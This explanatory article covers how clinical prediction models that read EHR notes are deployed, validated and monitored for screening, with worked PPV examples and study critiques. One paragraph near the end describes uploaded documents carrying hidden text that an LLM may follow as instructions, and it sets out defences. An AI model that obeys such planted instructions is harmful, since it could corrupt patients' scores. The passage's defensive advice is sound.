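# Deploying clinical prediction models in web applications for routine screening: validation, monitoring and clinician oversight

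## What a note-based screening tool does, and how its errors are counted

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns data about a patient into an estimated probability. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that the patient has a condition now, and a prognostic model estimates the chance that the patient will develop one later. Familiar examples estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease from age, smoking and a few measurements. Other models use the free-text notes that clinicians write, dictate or generate about a patient and file in the electronic health record (EHR). Software takes in the notes and prepares them, the model computes a score, and the software flags every patient whose score reaches a set value, called the referral threshold. A clinician sees the flag as an alert on a screen or a name on a list. Someone then has to interview, examine or test the patient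 to find out whether the flag was right. The screening tool is this whole process, and the model is one part of it.

Screening differs from ordinary diagnosis in who is examined. When a patient comes to a clinic because her memory is failing, something is probably wrong, and the clinician knows roughly where to look. A screening programme covers everyone who meets some rule, such as being over 65, and most of those people do not have the condition. They did not seek an examination, so a false flag causes them worry and leads to an appointment they would otherwise never have had.

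Note-based tools fall somewhere between the two. In large trials, for example, screening has not reduced deaths from ovarian cancer, as Funston, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using large language models to identify prediagnostic clinical features of ovarian cancer*, and most women learn they have it after they develop symptoms. A tool that searches notes for those symptoms covers everybody, as screening does, but it often finds complaints that patients have already made to a clinician who had no particular reason to connect them.

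### Why read the notes

Many prediction models use structured data, meaning diagnosis codes, prescriptions and laboratory values, but much of what clinicians write in their notes is never coded. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025), in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, measured how much in the records of 1.8 million Dutch general-practice patients. They extracted clinical concepts from the notes and searched the coded part of the same patient's record for entries of similar meaning. Only 13% of the concepts had a match there, and only 42% of coded entries had a match in the notes. The number of extracted concepts per coded event also varied by complaint. It was about 1.2 for diabetes visits and nearly 12 for depression visits. These figures count all concepts equally, so a passing mention of a cough carries as much weight as a first sign of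 dementia.

Funston and colleagues compared 136 women with ovarian cancer to 1,360 women without it. They used a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that can follow instructions about a note, to find 17 symptoms and signs from the year before diagnosis. Among women with cancer, codes showed bloating or a swollen abdomen in 10% and notes showed it in 51%. Among women without cancer, the figures were 3% and 18%. Adding notes to codes raised the share of women with at least one of the 17 features from 75% to 96% in the cancer group, and from 46% to 68% in the other. A tool that used both sources and flagged women on any single feature would flag most women without cancer like these, giving its clinic more false flags than it could handle.

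When the researchers used both notes and codes, 14 of the 17 features were significantly more common in the cancer group, compared with 8 when they used codes alone. This difference should be read with caution. The researchers included only cases whose clinicians had already ordered a scan or made a referral for possible ovarian cancer, so people who already suspected cancer may have written some of the notes. These women also had a median of 13 visits in the year, compared with 7 for the comparison group, so there was more text about them.

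A patient's worry about memory when test results are still normal has no standard diagnostic code, so clinicians record it in free text. Wang, Amariglio and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records*, looked for such concerns among 15,750 older adults in Massachusetts who had scored normally on a cognitive test. About 14% had one in their notes from the previous year, and only 1.2% of the notes contained one. Clinicians documented these concerns less often for patients from more deprived neighbourhoods. A tool that reads notes has the same gap, because it cannot flag concerns that clinicians did not record.

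The pattern extends beyond cancer and memory. *Artificial Intelligence for Opioid Safety Surveillance from Clinical Text*, a 2026 review of 47 studies, describes the same mismatch between the opioid problems clinicians write about and the ones they code. Most of those studies, however, used old records and did not run a tool in a working clinic.

### Three ways of putting a model to work

The simplest form is a web calculator, where the user types in a few values and the page returns a probability. Ma, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an Explainable Prognostic Model for Acute Ischemic Stroke*, offer one with six inputs that estimates the chance of a poor outcome three months after a stroke. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression*, from November 2026, describes another with nine inputs for chronic lung disease, which displays a probability and deliberately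 gives no referral advice. The user of a calculator has to judge whether the patient resembles those used to develop the model, find each value, enter it correctly in the right unit, and decide what to do with a result such as 17%.

A web application can instead take the notes themselves. Tyagi, Magdamo and colleagues (2022), in *NeuraHealth*, built one for cognitive impairment. The user uploads a file of EHR notes, and in under five seconds the application returns a probability and the passages that contributed to it. *Echocardiography Report Translation and Inference Based on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of LLaMA Models* (April 2026) describes a related design, in which the user pastes the text of a heart-scan report into a box and language models translate and interpret it. Uploading avoids typing errors, but the user must pick the right notes for the right patient, make sure none are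 missing, and have permission to send them to the server. The user must also think to upload them. If clinicians upload notes only for patients who already worry them, they are getting a second opinion on a selected group rather than screening, and the condition is more common in that group than in the clinic as a whole.

In the third arrangement, the tool takes its data directly from the record system, so nobody types or uploads anything. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) is a diabetes dashboard that scores all eligible patients in a batch when a clinician presses a button. It excludes people who already have diabetes. Diagnosis codes alone are not enough to identify them, so it also checks notes, medication and laboratory results. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* (October 2025) describes MiADE, a tool inside the live record system of a London hospital. MiADE picks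 diagnoses, drugs and allergies out of a note and offers them to the clinician for checking. It is not a screening tool, but its use gives an idea of scale. In about ten weeks of 2024, it processed 1,645 documents and added 317 entries to the records of 111 patients.

When a tool receives its input automatically, clinicians no longer have to select or transfer it, but they do have to respond to output they didn't request. The hospital also has to build and maintain the connection. Some tools combine automatic and manual input. *Early and fair COVID-19 outcome risk assessment using robust feature selection* describes a web application, made in 2023, that opens from the patient's record, fills in what it can from codes, and prompts the clinician to enter whatever is missing.

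These differences affect how to interpret the evidence. A study of a calculator with six typed values does not show whether uploaded notes arrive complete. Studies of automatic tools also include patients whom no clinician would have thought to look up.

### Counting the errors

A hypothetical clinic has 10,000 patients, 5% of whom have the condition. The tool flags 85% of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The second column below shows the results for this clinic, and the third shows them for a clinic where only 1% have the condition.

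| | 5% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 500 | 100 |
| True flags | 425 | 85 |
| Missed cases | 75 | 15 |
| False flags | 950 | 990 |
| Patients correctly left unflagged | 8,550 | 8,910 |
| Positive predictive value | 31% (425 of 1,375) | 8% (85 of 1,075) |
| Negative predictive value | 99.1% (8,550 of 8,625) | 99.8% (8,910 of 8,925) |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not. Clinicians meet the PPV every day. In the first clinic they assess about three flagged patients to find one who is ill, and in the second about thirteen. The tool is exactly the same in both. What changed is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, and its effect follows from the formula:

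PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When a condition is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because even a small error rate produces many false positives among so many healthy people. At 1% prevalence and the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98% to bring the PPV back to 31%. A developer can raise specificity by raising the threshold, but the tool will then miss some of the 85 cases it had correctly flagged.

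The tool's NPV and accuracy can both be falsely reassuring. Its NPV is 99.1%, but 95% of the patients in that clinic did not have the condition to begin with. Its accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is just under 90%, while a tool that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate.

The example also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but in real tools they sometimes change. In January 2026, the hospital group Mass General Brigham announced an LLM-based tool that reads notes for signs of cognitive impairment. The group's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* reports that sensitivity fell from 91% in a balanced test to 62% in a sample where a third of the patients were positive, with specificity at 98%. Prevalence alone cannot explain the fall, because sensitivity concerns only people who have the condition. The patients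 or their notes must have differed in some other way, or the developers had fitted the tool too closely to the first sample. With 62% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the tool would miss 190 of the 500 ill patients in the first invented clinic and raise 190 false flags instead of 950. The sample with the lower sensitivity still had a prevalence of 33%, well above the 5% or 1% in the invented clinics.

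All of these figures depend on knowing who has the condition. Researchers determine this with a reference standard, an assessment they agree to treat as the truth, but it can be unreliable. In the Mass General Brigham study, an independent expert reviewed the cases where the tool and the human reviewers disagreed, and sided with the tool in 58% of them.

Two further measures describe the score before anyone applies a threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Implementation and Updating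 of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary model that has an AUC of 0.9 but adds ten percentage points to the risk of every low-risk patient. A patient whose true risk is 0.1% is given a predicted risk of 10.1%, and a clinic that acts at 10% would treat that patient as high-risk.

### How far published models get

Saelmans and colleagues searched the literature from 2010 to the start of 2024 and found 37 publications describing 56 prognostic models in clinical use. Researchers had externally validated 27% of the models, meaning that they had measured accuracy on data from outside the development setting. They had studied the effect on care in some way for 68%, and developers had updated 13% after launch. The reviewers rated 86% of the publications at high risk of bias, largely because the data came from routine records, a criterion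 they consider too strict. Their overall conclusion that the models can improve care is generous, because they found no pragmatic randomised trial and their count of impact studies includes pilots, retrospective analyses and surveys of user satisfaction.

Of the 56 models in the review, 35 ran inside a hospital's information system and 18 as web applications. In the review's list of models, 7 of the 18 web applications had been externally validated, compared with 6 of the 35 built-in models. Only 4 of the web applications had any assessment of their impact on care, compared with 31 of the built-in models. (The list contains two fewer impact assessments than the review's headline figure, too small a difference to affect the comparison.) Impact assessments are likely more common for built-in models because a hospital can see what happens after it installs a model in its own system, whereas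 the maker of a public web page seldom knows who used it or on which patients. The review excluded models that detect a disease already present, so it does not cover many note-based screening tools.

Many public calculators lacked basic documentation and input checks well before this. In March 2015 Jie Ma, Doug Altman and Gary Collins of Oxford searched Google for online risk calculators and examined 116 models; their abstract appears in the conference collection by Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues (2017), *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*. Only 8 websites cited a validation of the model, and fewer than half cited the article describing its development. The pages for 56 of the models neither stated nor checked the permitted range of continuous values such as age or blood pressure. A 2018 review of 73 heart-risk calculators, *Clinical Validity, Understandability,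 and Actionability of Online Cardiovascular Disease Risk Calculators*, found that a quarter did not specify which model they used.

Independent checking has still not become routine. *Systematic review of 99 extremity bone malignancy survival prediction models* (January 2025) reports external validation for 24% of the models, but independent researchers had validated only three.

A public web page is weak evidence that a model is ready for use, because such pages are easy to make. Free frameworks such as Streamlit and R Shiny turn a finished model into an interactive page, and the tests developers then run check the software. The evaluation of *DR-LabStack* (2026), a web system for predicting diabetic eye disease, covers how four existing models fit together in one interface, and its developers do not present the models' original accuracy figures as their own results. The developers of a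 twelve-input stroke calculator confirmed that its page gives the same answers as the underlying model, which is worth doing but does not show that the answers are right. Their paper, *Early prediction of 3-month functional outcome after acute ischemic stroke* (September 2026), calls the calculator a research prototype and rules out using it for clinical decisions until others have validated it. *Development and internal validation of a machine-learning model for 3-year mortality* carries a similar warning about a lung cancer calculator from the same month, and both calculators are open to anyone online.

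Ma and colleagues built their stroke calculator on 1,017 patients from one Beijing hospital and acknowledge that they did not validate it externally. They still propose it for early decisions such as admission to a stroke unit, even though one of its six inputs, the length of the hospital stay, is not known until discharge.

NeuraHealth, the upload tool for cognitive impairment, is the closest of these examples to routine screening from notes, but its evidence falls well short of its claims. Tyagi and colleagues present the application as designed for real-world use by doctors and patients, and suggest that a facility could screen all its patients every month. They tested the model on 52 patients from the same health system as the training data, and it classified 88% correctly. The paper compares this with 77% for brain scans and 80% for neuropsychological tests, figures taken from earlier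 publications. With 52 patients, a 95% confidence interval around 88% runs from roughly 77% to 95%, so the claimed advantage could be due to chance. The reported figures are also inconsistent. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them, but the paper gives 91% sensitivity, 90% specificity and 88% accuracy. The model may still be quite good, but a working application is not evidence of that.

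A clinic that plans to rely on such a tool has to check that the model receives the right text intact, test whether its scores are accurate on past records and then on the clinic's own new patients, and choose a threshold. It then has to find out what clinicians do with the flags and whether patients benefit, and decide who will watch for declines in performance and who is responsible for the result.

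## From an uploaded note to a risk score

Suppose a clinic screens for cognitive impairment with a web application, and a staff member uploads a scanned letter about a 74-year-old woman. The letter includes "Daughter says she repeats questions. Denies getting lost. Mother had dementia." Before a clinician sees a score, software has to link the letter to the right patient, turn the image into text, add her other notes, and pass everything to the model. A mistake in any of these steps rarely produces an error message, because most models return a number for whatever text they receive. The table gives a typical failure at each step and a check that would catch it.

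| Step | What can go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Staff share an account, so nobody knows who ran the tool | Personal accounts, with access limited by role |
| Upload | A page or a whole file is missing | The tool shows the number of pages and the dates covered, and the user confirms them |
| Patient matching | The letter belongs to someone with a similar name | Software compares two identifiers in the letter, such as date of birth and record number, with the selected patient |
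| Text extraction | The software misreads a scan or mixes up two columns | The user sees the extracted text beside the original page |
| Choice of notes | The notes are too old, too few or written too late | A fixed time window, and no score below a minimum amount of text |
| Removal of identifiers | A name stays in, or a medical term disappears | Staff compare a sample of notes before and after removal |
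| Model | The server loads the wrong version | The server scores a few test notes with known results at each start |
| Stored score | The score goes to the wrong record | The software saves it with the patient, the notes used, the time and the model version |
| Display | The clinician sees an old score as if it were new | The screen shows the date of the score and the passages behind it |
| Log | Nobody can reconstruct a disputed result | The software records every request, including failed ones |

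Studies of web tools rarely report how often these steps fail. *Differential diagnosis of eczema and psoriasis using routine clinical data* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool whose users can type in blood results or upload a picture of the laboratory report, which optical character recognition (OCR) converts into text. The tool classified 73% of 469 further patients correctly, but the paper gives no error rate for the OCR, so a wrong answer could come from the model or from a misread digit. Software can at least reject an impossible blood count, but it has no similar test for a letter whose meaning has been reversed because the scan lost the word "denies".

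A simple way to find input problems is to show reviewers only what the model received. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used this method to evaluate a medication-review system. Clinicians first saw exactly the patient data the system had received and decided whether it was enough to judge the case. They excluded 23 cases for poor data before grading any of the system's answers. That system used structured data, but a clinic could do the same with a sample of uploaded notes.

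### Which notes the model gets

A model should receive the same kind of text in use as in training. If its developers trained it on a year of notes, the score for a single letter may be low simply because most of the record is missing. Some web calculators also hide missing information. *Development and implementation of a machine learning-based tool* describes a form for estimating risk in heart disease whose nine fields are preset to the median values of the training data. If a user skips a field, the score is based partly on that median instead of the patient's own value. When a note-based tool has too little text, it should show a warning instead of a score that could falsely reassure the user.

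The time window needs equal care. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of early diagnosis built from 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission. Laboratory results there became readable a median of 1.2 hours after the time stamped on them, and radiology reports 1.8 hours after. Selecting past data by the stamped time therefore gives a model some results that a live tool would not yet have. Selecting by filing time avoids this.

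Much of the text in a typical record is also old. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which the author had typed only 18% of the text, while 46% was copied and 36% came from templates. In the 500 hospital admissions examined in *CARE* (2026), about 20% of sentences repeated something from earlier in the same admission. If one clinician writes "possible memory loss" and colleagues copy it forward for three years, a model can mistake one old suspicion for a dozen recent observations. Copying can also keep a diagnosis in the record after somebody has ruled it out.

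Copied text also takes up space. Many models accept a limited amount of text, and software often cuts off the rest without telling the user. Cahoon and colleagues built a program that uses the record system's own information about templates and copying to delete template text and keep only the first instance of a copied passage. It removed 47% of the text in the charts of 1,000 patients, and in the team's tests on other patient groups, accuracy at extracting facts and predicting outcomes hardly changed. This supports removing the text to reduce cost, but not to improve accuracy. Physicians who checked samples of the removed passages judged that between 0.3% and 6.6% of that text was the note author's own writing. The higher figure would be a concern for a screening tool that may depend on a single sentence in a long record.

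### Two ways of reading a note

The older method searches the note for terms in a large medical vocabulary and replaces each with a code for a medical concept. A classifier trained on earlier patients then turns the codes into a probability. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool of this kind that screens for opioid misuse at the University of Wisconsin's hospital. Its vocabulary has separate codes for "heroin misuse" and "history of heroin misuse", so the classifier can treat past and present misuse differently.

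The other method gives the text to an LLM with a fixed prompt. In the study of memory concerns described in the previous section, Wang and colleagues split each note into pieces of up to 300 words. They used the prompt to ask whether each piece mentioned a cognitive concern and to request the relevant words verbatim. They first ran all the notes through a small open model tuned to miss as little as possible, then used the larger GPT-4o for the second stage.

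In the letter about the 74-year-old, a concept program would easily find "dementia", which refers to her mother, and might miss "repeats questions". An LLM is more likely to interpret both sentences correctly. But its answers can change with the wording of the prompt or the version of the model, so a clinic has to keep both fixed and test again when either changes. An LLM can also report something that isn't in the note. If it is asked for a verbatim quotation, ordinary software can search the note for the quoted words. This catches an invented quotation but not a misunderstood one. Splitting notes into pieces adds another risk, because it can separate a heading such as "Family history" from the word "dementia".

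Both methods have had trouble with negation. The Wisconsin team left the negation module of its concept program switched off because the screener did not use it. With the module off, "denies heroin use" can produce the same concept as "uses heroin". The classifier may still do well, since it weighs many concepts together. But if someone later switched the module on, the classifier would receive input that differs from its training data.

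In *A Large Language Model Screening Tool to Target Patients*, Savage, Wang and Shieh (2023) trained a small language model to find active bleeding in admission notes, so that the hospital could avoid reminding doctors to prescribe blood thinners to those patients. Of its 12 false positives among 300 test notes, 7 came from negated phrases such as "denies melena" (melena is black stool caused by bleeding) and 2 from bleeding in the distant past. It also missed 24 of the 72 patients who were bleeding, and their doctors would still have received the reminder. In 6 of these cases the bleeding was incidental to the main complaint, and in another 6 the note used an abbreviation such as "SAH" (bleeding around the brain). The model could take only the first 2,000 characters of a note, about a page. Current LLMs are far larger and should make fewer of these mistakes, but these errors are a good starting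 point for a test file. A clinic can write fifty short sentences with "denies", "history of", "mother had" and its own local abbreviations, and run them whenever the software changes.

Two-stage searches like the one Wang and colleagues used lose any case that the first stage wrongly rejects. *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation* reports a search for documented dementia and other brain conditions in 210,761 clinical summaries. An LLM answered one question about each summary and passed 17,932 of them to a second prompt with three questions. An audit of 100 summaries gave a sensitivity of 96%, but that figure does not describe the whole search, because half of the audited summaries came from the small group that the LLM had finally marked positive. Of the 25 audited summaries that had been rejected at the first question, two should have passed.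 If the same 8% applied to all 193,000 rejected summaries, the first question missed about 15,000, well over the roughly 8,400 positive findings that the search produced. With only 25 summaries, the real rate could be much lower or higher, which is a reason to audit several hundred rejected notes before trusting this kind of filter.

The two methods can also work together. In *Extracting Patient History from Clinical Text* (2025), LLMs made fewer errors when they also received the concepts that a conventional program had found. Another option is for staff to correct the extracted concepts, which the prototype in *Clinical entity-aware domain adaptation in low resource setting for inflammatory bowel disease* displays before storing them. Manual correction is sensible for a small number of patients but would take too long for routine screening of thousands.

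### Notes that already name the diagnosis

Suppose the letter had ended with "known mild cognitive impairment, review in six months". The tool would flag the patient correctly but add no new information. When researchers test a model on past records, notes like this raise its accuracy without making it better at finding undiagnosed patients. Leakage is the general term for input that contains the answer, or traces of it that would not exist when the tool is meant to be used.

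Models can be much less accurate when a note does not name the diagnosis. In a test by Li and colleagues, only 43% of the diagnoses that the early record supported appeared word for word in the input. LLMs without special training for the task recovered 37% to 65% of the named diagnoses but only 3% to 31% of those they had to infer. A model trained for the task recovered 56% of the diagnoses it had to infer. These models had to produce a list of diagnoses from scratch, which is harder than answering yes or no about one condition. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) reports a smaller gap for a trained model that scored a fixed set of diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.87 when the note named the diagnosis and 0.82 when it did not. The size of the gap evidently depends on the task, so developers of a screening tool should report accuracy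 separately for patients whose notes do not mention the condition.

Results for cognitive impairment fit this pattern. A systematic review, *Natural language processing of electronic health records*, gives a median sensitivity of 91% for established dementia and 76% for mild or early impairment. Early disease is harder to recognise anyway, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. *Explainable Patient-Level Cognitive Impairment Screening via Temporal, Semantic, and Psycholinguistic Multimodal AI* reports accuracy of at least 99.997%, or about one error in 33,000, and leakage is a much more likely explanation for that result. Clinicians agree far less often about who is impaired. The training labels came from diagnosis codes, and the notes probably contained much the same information. The paper acknowledges that the model may partly reflect clinicians' concerns and documentation habits,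 and calls for validation against diagnoses made by clinicians.

Models that use structured data have the same weakness. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, found that 40% of published models for predicting events during a hospital stay used diagnosis codes, which hospitals finalise only after discharge. When they trained their own models on such codes to predict death in hospital, the code for brain death was among the most important predictors.

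An obvious remedy is to remove the telltale words, and deleting them is safer than replacing them with a placeholder. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), simple text classifiers picked the right diagnosis category from 49.1% of unaltered summaries. When the researchers replaced diagnosis terms with a placeholder, the figure rose to 52.5%, probably because the number and position of the placeholders were informative. When they deleted the terms instead, it was 49.5%, so the rest of the text was evidently enough for the classifiers to do as well as before.

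Developers can also remove too much from a note. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework*, which presents a model for children's respiratory disease, masked words such as "wheeze" and "bronchitis". It later dropped the whole respiratory examination field because the field contained phrases such as "wheeze present". Wheeze was part of one of the labels, so this made the test stricter. But a doctor hears a wheeze before making a diagnosis, so a working tool could reasonably use it. Developers only need to remove information that nobody would have had at the time of screening.

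Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, tried to predict which patients would go home the day after spine surgery. Even after they filtered notes by date, their model relied on words about discharge, because staff write about plans before carrying them out. Masking those words lowered the AUC from 0.88 to 0.85. In a second experiment, which combined notes with structured data, three of four masked models flagged no patients at the usual cut-off of 0.5. The researchers attribute this to the masking, but their tables don't support a direct comparison, because about 22% of the patients in the unmasked evaluation went home the next day, while the masked results imply about 4%.

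Cho and colleagues also used only notes from the day of surgery for patients who went home the next day, but could include several days of notes for patients with long stays. A live tool cannot follow this rule because nobody knows the discharge date yet, and the extra notes may reveal who stayed longer. Notes should come from the same time window for every patient.

It helps to decide before the analysis which information counts as too late. Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, are developing a tool to find people with this often overlooked connective tissue disorder. When they look for associated conditions, they will count only diagnoses recorded before the patient's first code for the disorder. They will then repeat the main analyses with later diagnoses included to see how much the results change.

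### The Wisconsin pipeline

The opioid screener at the University of Wisconsin uses a note-based model connected to the hospital's records. It screens adult inpatients without anyone uploading notes. Afshar and colleagues describe the setup in enough detail for another hospital to copy it.

When a clinician files a note, an interface program sends it from the record system as a message in HL7, a standard format for exchanging health data. A program on a Microsoft cloud server saves the message and confirms receipt to the sender. Every 15 minutes, a script passes the new text to cTAKES, an open-source program that finds medical concepts, and stores the resulting codes with the patient's identifier, the hospital stay and the time of the note.

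The software then combines all notes from the first 24 hours after arrival into one document. A neural network, trained using other patients' screening interviews, converts the codes into a probability of opioid misuse, and the cloud platform stores the result. The record system requests this score only when a clinician opens the patient's chart. If the score has reached the referral threshold, the clinician sees an alert recommending a consultation with the addiction service.

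The team set targets of 1,000 notes per minute and 99.9% availability, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year. It also planned a limit on errors but did not publish the number. These were goals, not measured results, although the alert did arrive within minutes of a new note during a silent test before launch.

Requesting the score when the chart opens shows the alert to someone who is already thinking about the patient. But a missing alert could mean that the score is low, the script hasn't run yet, or the service is down. A score computed two hours after arrival is also based on far less text than the full day of notes used in training. A small status line with the time of the last score and the number of notes it used would make these differences visible.

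Security approval delayed the project more than the technical work did, especially approval for sending patient data between Microsoft's cloud and that of Epic, the record-system vendor. Getting acceptable security monitoring in place took another six months. The paper warns that the start-up costs may be too high for small health systems, which helps explain why an upload page is tempting.

### Uploading by hand or connecting to the record

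An upload page needs no connection to the record system, and it can accept documents that the record lacks. For example, the mobile application in *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) lets clinicians attach referral letters and questionnaires as well as notes. The drawback is that patients are screened only if staff choose to upload their documents.

The clinic in the previous section had 10,000 patients, 500 of them with the condition, and a tool with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Suppose staff upload notes for the 1,000 patients who worry them most, and 200 of these have the condition. The tool flags 170 of them, along with 80 people who do not have it. Its PPV is now 68%, compared with 31% when the clinic screened everyone, and the clinicians will probably be pleased with it. Yet 330 of the 500 patients with the condition are not flagged, 300 of them because nobody uploaded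 their notes. The clinic will not notice these missed patients unless it compares the upload log with a list of everyone who was eligible.

Results can also fail to reach the patient's record. *LC‐Pred*, a web tool for liver cirrhosis, accepts a spreadsheet of many patients and returns an Excel file with the predictions in additional columns. If nobody copies the predictions into the records, the next doctor will not know that a patient was flagged, and the file with everyone's results stays on somebody's computer.

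SMART on FHIR is a middle way, a set of standards that lets an outside application open from within the record system. FHIR defines the format of the data, and SMART handles the login and passes the identity of the patient whose chart is open to the application. The COVID-19 tool in *Early and fair COVID-19 outcome risk assessment using robust feature selection* works this way. The clinician can check the values it takes from the record's codes before relying on the score. Starting from the open chart removes most of the risk of using the wrong patient's data, but somebody still has to open the application, so it does not by itself screen everyone. The codes may also be incomplete, so a patient without a code for dementia may still have it. FHIR can carry notes as well, but a note-based tool would need permission to retrieve them and a way to write its result back to the record.

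| | Manual upload | SMART on FHIR application | Automatic feed, as in Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is screened | Patients chosen by staff | Patients for whom someone opens the application | Every patient who meets the rule |
| Source of the text | Files chosen by staff | The open patient's record | All notes in the time window |
| Where the result goes | Often a web page or a download | The application, or the record if it can write back | An alert in the chart |
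| Main obstacle | Incomplete and selective input | Permission and setup for each record system | Cost and security approval |

### What a research web system still lacks

*DR-LabStack*, the web system for diabetic eye disease, takes typed values rather than notes, but it is a useful example because its developers tested the software in September 2026 and published its faults. All four models loaded and received the values in the right order. But every form accepted −999 as a laboratory value, and the server accepted a code of 9 for a yes-or-no question. When the developers entered zero in every field, one model returned the high-risk class. The page displays only "High Risk" or "Low Risk", with no probability.

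One model needs a scaler, a companion file that converts values to the scale used in training. If this file is missing, the server loads the model without it and only logs a warning. The developers also could not match every model file to a published experiment. The page describes one model as having four rules, but its file contains 91 with non-zero weights. Without a match, nobody can tell which published accuracy figure, if any, applies to the model the page uses.

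The server also starts in debug mode, a setting for programmers that can reveal internal details, and has loose rules about which other websites may send it requests. The developers call it a research system and say it still needs checks of type, range and units on the server, a fixed link between each model and its companion files, stricter security, and tests with clinicians. A note-based tool needs all of these and the checks on text.

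*DIASENTINEL*, the diabetes dashboard, shows the original records below its generated report, which lets the clinician compare the two. The records come straight from the database, so no LLM can alter them. However, the page reuses the risk score from the last batch run, so newer laboratory results could appear beneath an older score. Showing the date of the score would let the clinician notice this.

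### Privacy and hidden instructions

The choice of model affects where patient data go. Savage and colleagues used a small model partly because they could run it on a local computer, though they expected a larger one to be more accurate. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o in a cloud environment that met US health-privacy rules. The psychiatric application can run its model on the device, and a label under each answer shows the clinician whether a cloud model produced it. A clinic should encrypt the data, limit access and set a date for deleting uploaded files, whichever arrangement it chooses.

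Removing names before sending a note elsewhere reduces the harm if someone intercepts it, but software can overlook a nickname or mistake the "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for a surname. If it removes all dates, the model's input no longer shows whether a fall happened last week or ten years ago, so it is better to replace them with intervals. The clinic also has to keep a key that links the text to the patient so that it can file the score.

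Keeping a record of what a calculator displays can be safer than storing nothing. The public calculator in *Predicting orchiectomy in testicular torsion using hybrid machine learning and explainable AI* encrypts its traffic and keeps no patient data. That suits an open web page, but a clinic that relied on such a page could not check later what it had displayed for a particular patient. For routine screening, the clinic should keep a log inside its own protected systems.

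With LLMs, there is also a risk that an uploaded document contains text that the model follows as an instruction, and a person looking at the page may not notice it. Developers should keep the document separate from the prompt and treat everything in it as material to analyse. They should also accept only answers in a fixed format, confirm that quoted passages appear on the visible page, and give the model no ability to send messages, open other records or change anything. Limiting what the model can do matters most because no filter catches every case, and with these limits a manipulated model can do no worse than return a wrong score for one patient. A concept-based classifier does not follow instructions, though misleading text can still change its score.

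## Testing the model on past records

Once the right text reaches the model, a clinic can run the model on old notes and compare the results with what it now knows about those patients. This costs little and affects nobody's care. But the test can easily make the model look better than it is, usually because the test patients were easier to classify than the ones the model will screen, or because somebody adjusted the model after seeing its mistakes.

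### Choosing the patients and the reference standard

Suppose the clinic with 10,000 patients, 5% of whom have cognitive impairment, wants to test a tool that screens for it. The test should cover everyone the tool would have screened in some past period, or a random sample of them. That might mean all patients over 65 who came in during the first half of last year and had no dementia diagnosis. Comparing 100 memory-clinic patients with 100 healthy volunteers would be quicker, but it would leave out people who are hard to classify, such as those who are forgetful because they are depressed or sleep badly.

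*Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) defines its title term as testing a model in the population and setting where it will be used. Its example is T-MACS, which estimates the chance of a heart attack in people who come to an emergency department with chest pain. The model's developers built and tested it in Manchester hospitals. That is good evidence for a hospital in Manchester, but a London hospital would need a test on its own patients. A further study from Australia and New Zealand offers little evidence for either hospital. On this view, calling any model "validated" without naming the patients is a mistake. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* adds that patients and measurements change over time, so even a good local result eventually goes out of date.

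External validation therefore matters more to some clinics than to others. Sperrin and colleagues argue that a hospital that built a model on a large sample of its own patients may not need external validation. It still has to correct for overfitting, which occurs when a model learns quirks of its training data that do not recur in other patients. One way is to repeat the whole development process on many random resamples of the data and measure how much accuracy drops. For a model of muscle injuries in elite footballers, this correction lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.59. A clinic that buys or downloads a tool has to test it on its own patients, although studies from other sites can show how much accuracy varies from place to place.

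Many prediction models come from academic hospitals, whose patients are unusual. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* (Van Maurik, Doodeman and colleagues, 2024) describes a heart-risk model from a specialist centre that severely overestimated risk in an ordinary hospital. The ordinary hospital's patients were older and had more risk factors, but fewer of them had the event it predicted.

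The test notes should come from a later period than the training notes, and no patient may have notes in both sets. The clinic should fix the model version, settings, threshold and, for an LLM, the prompt before anyone looks at the results. Anyone who rewrites the prompt after reading the errors has in effect trained the model on those patients, and needs new patients for the test.

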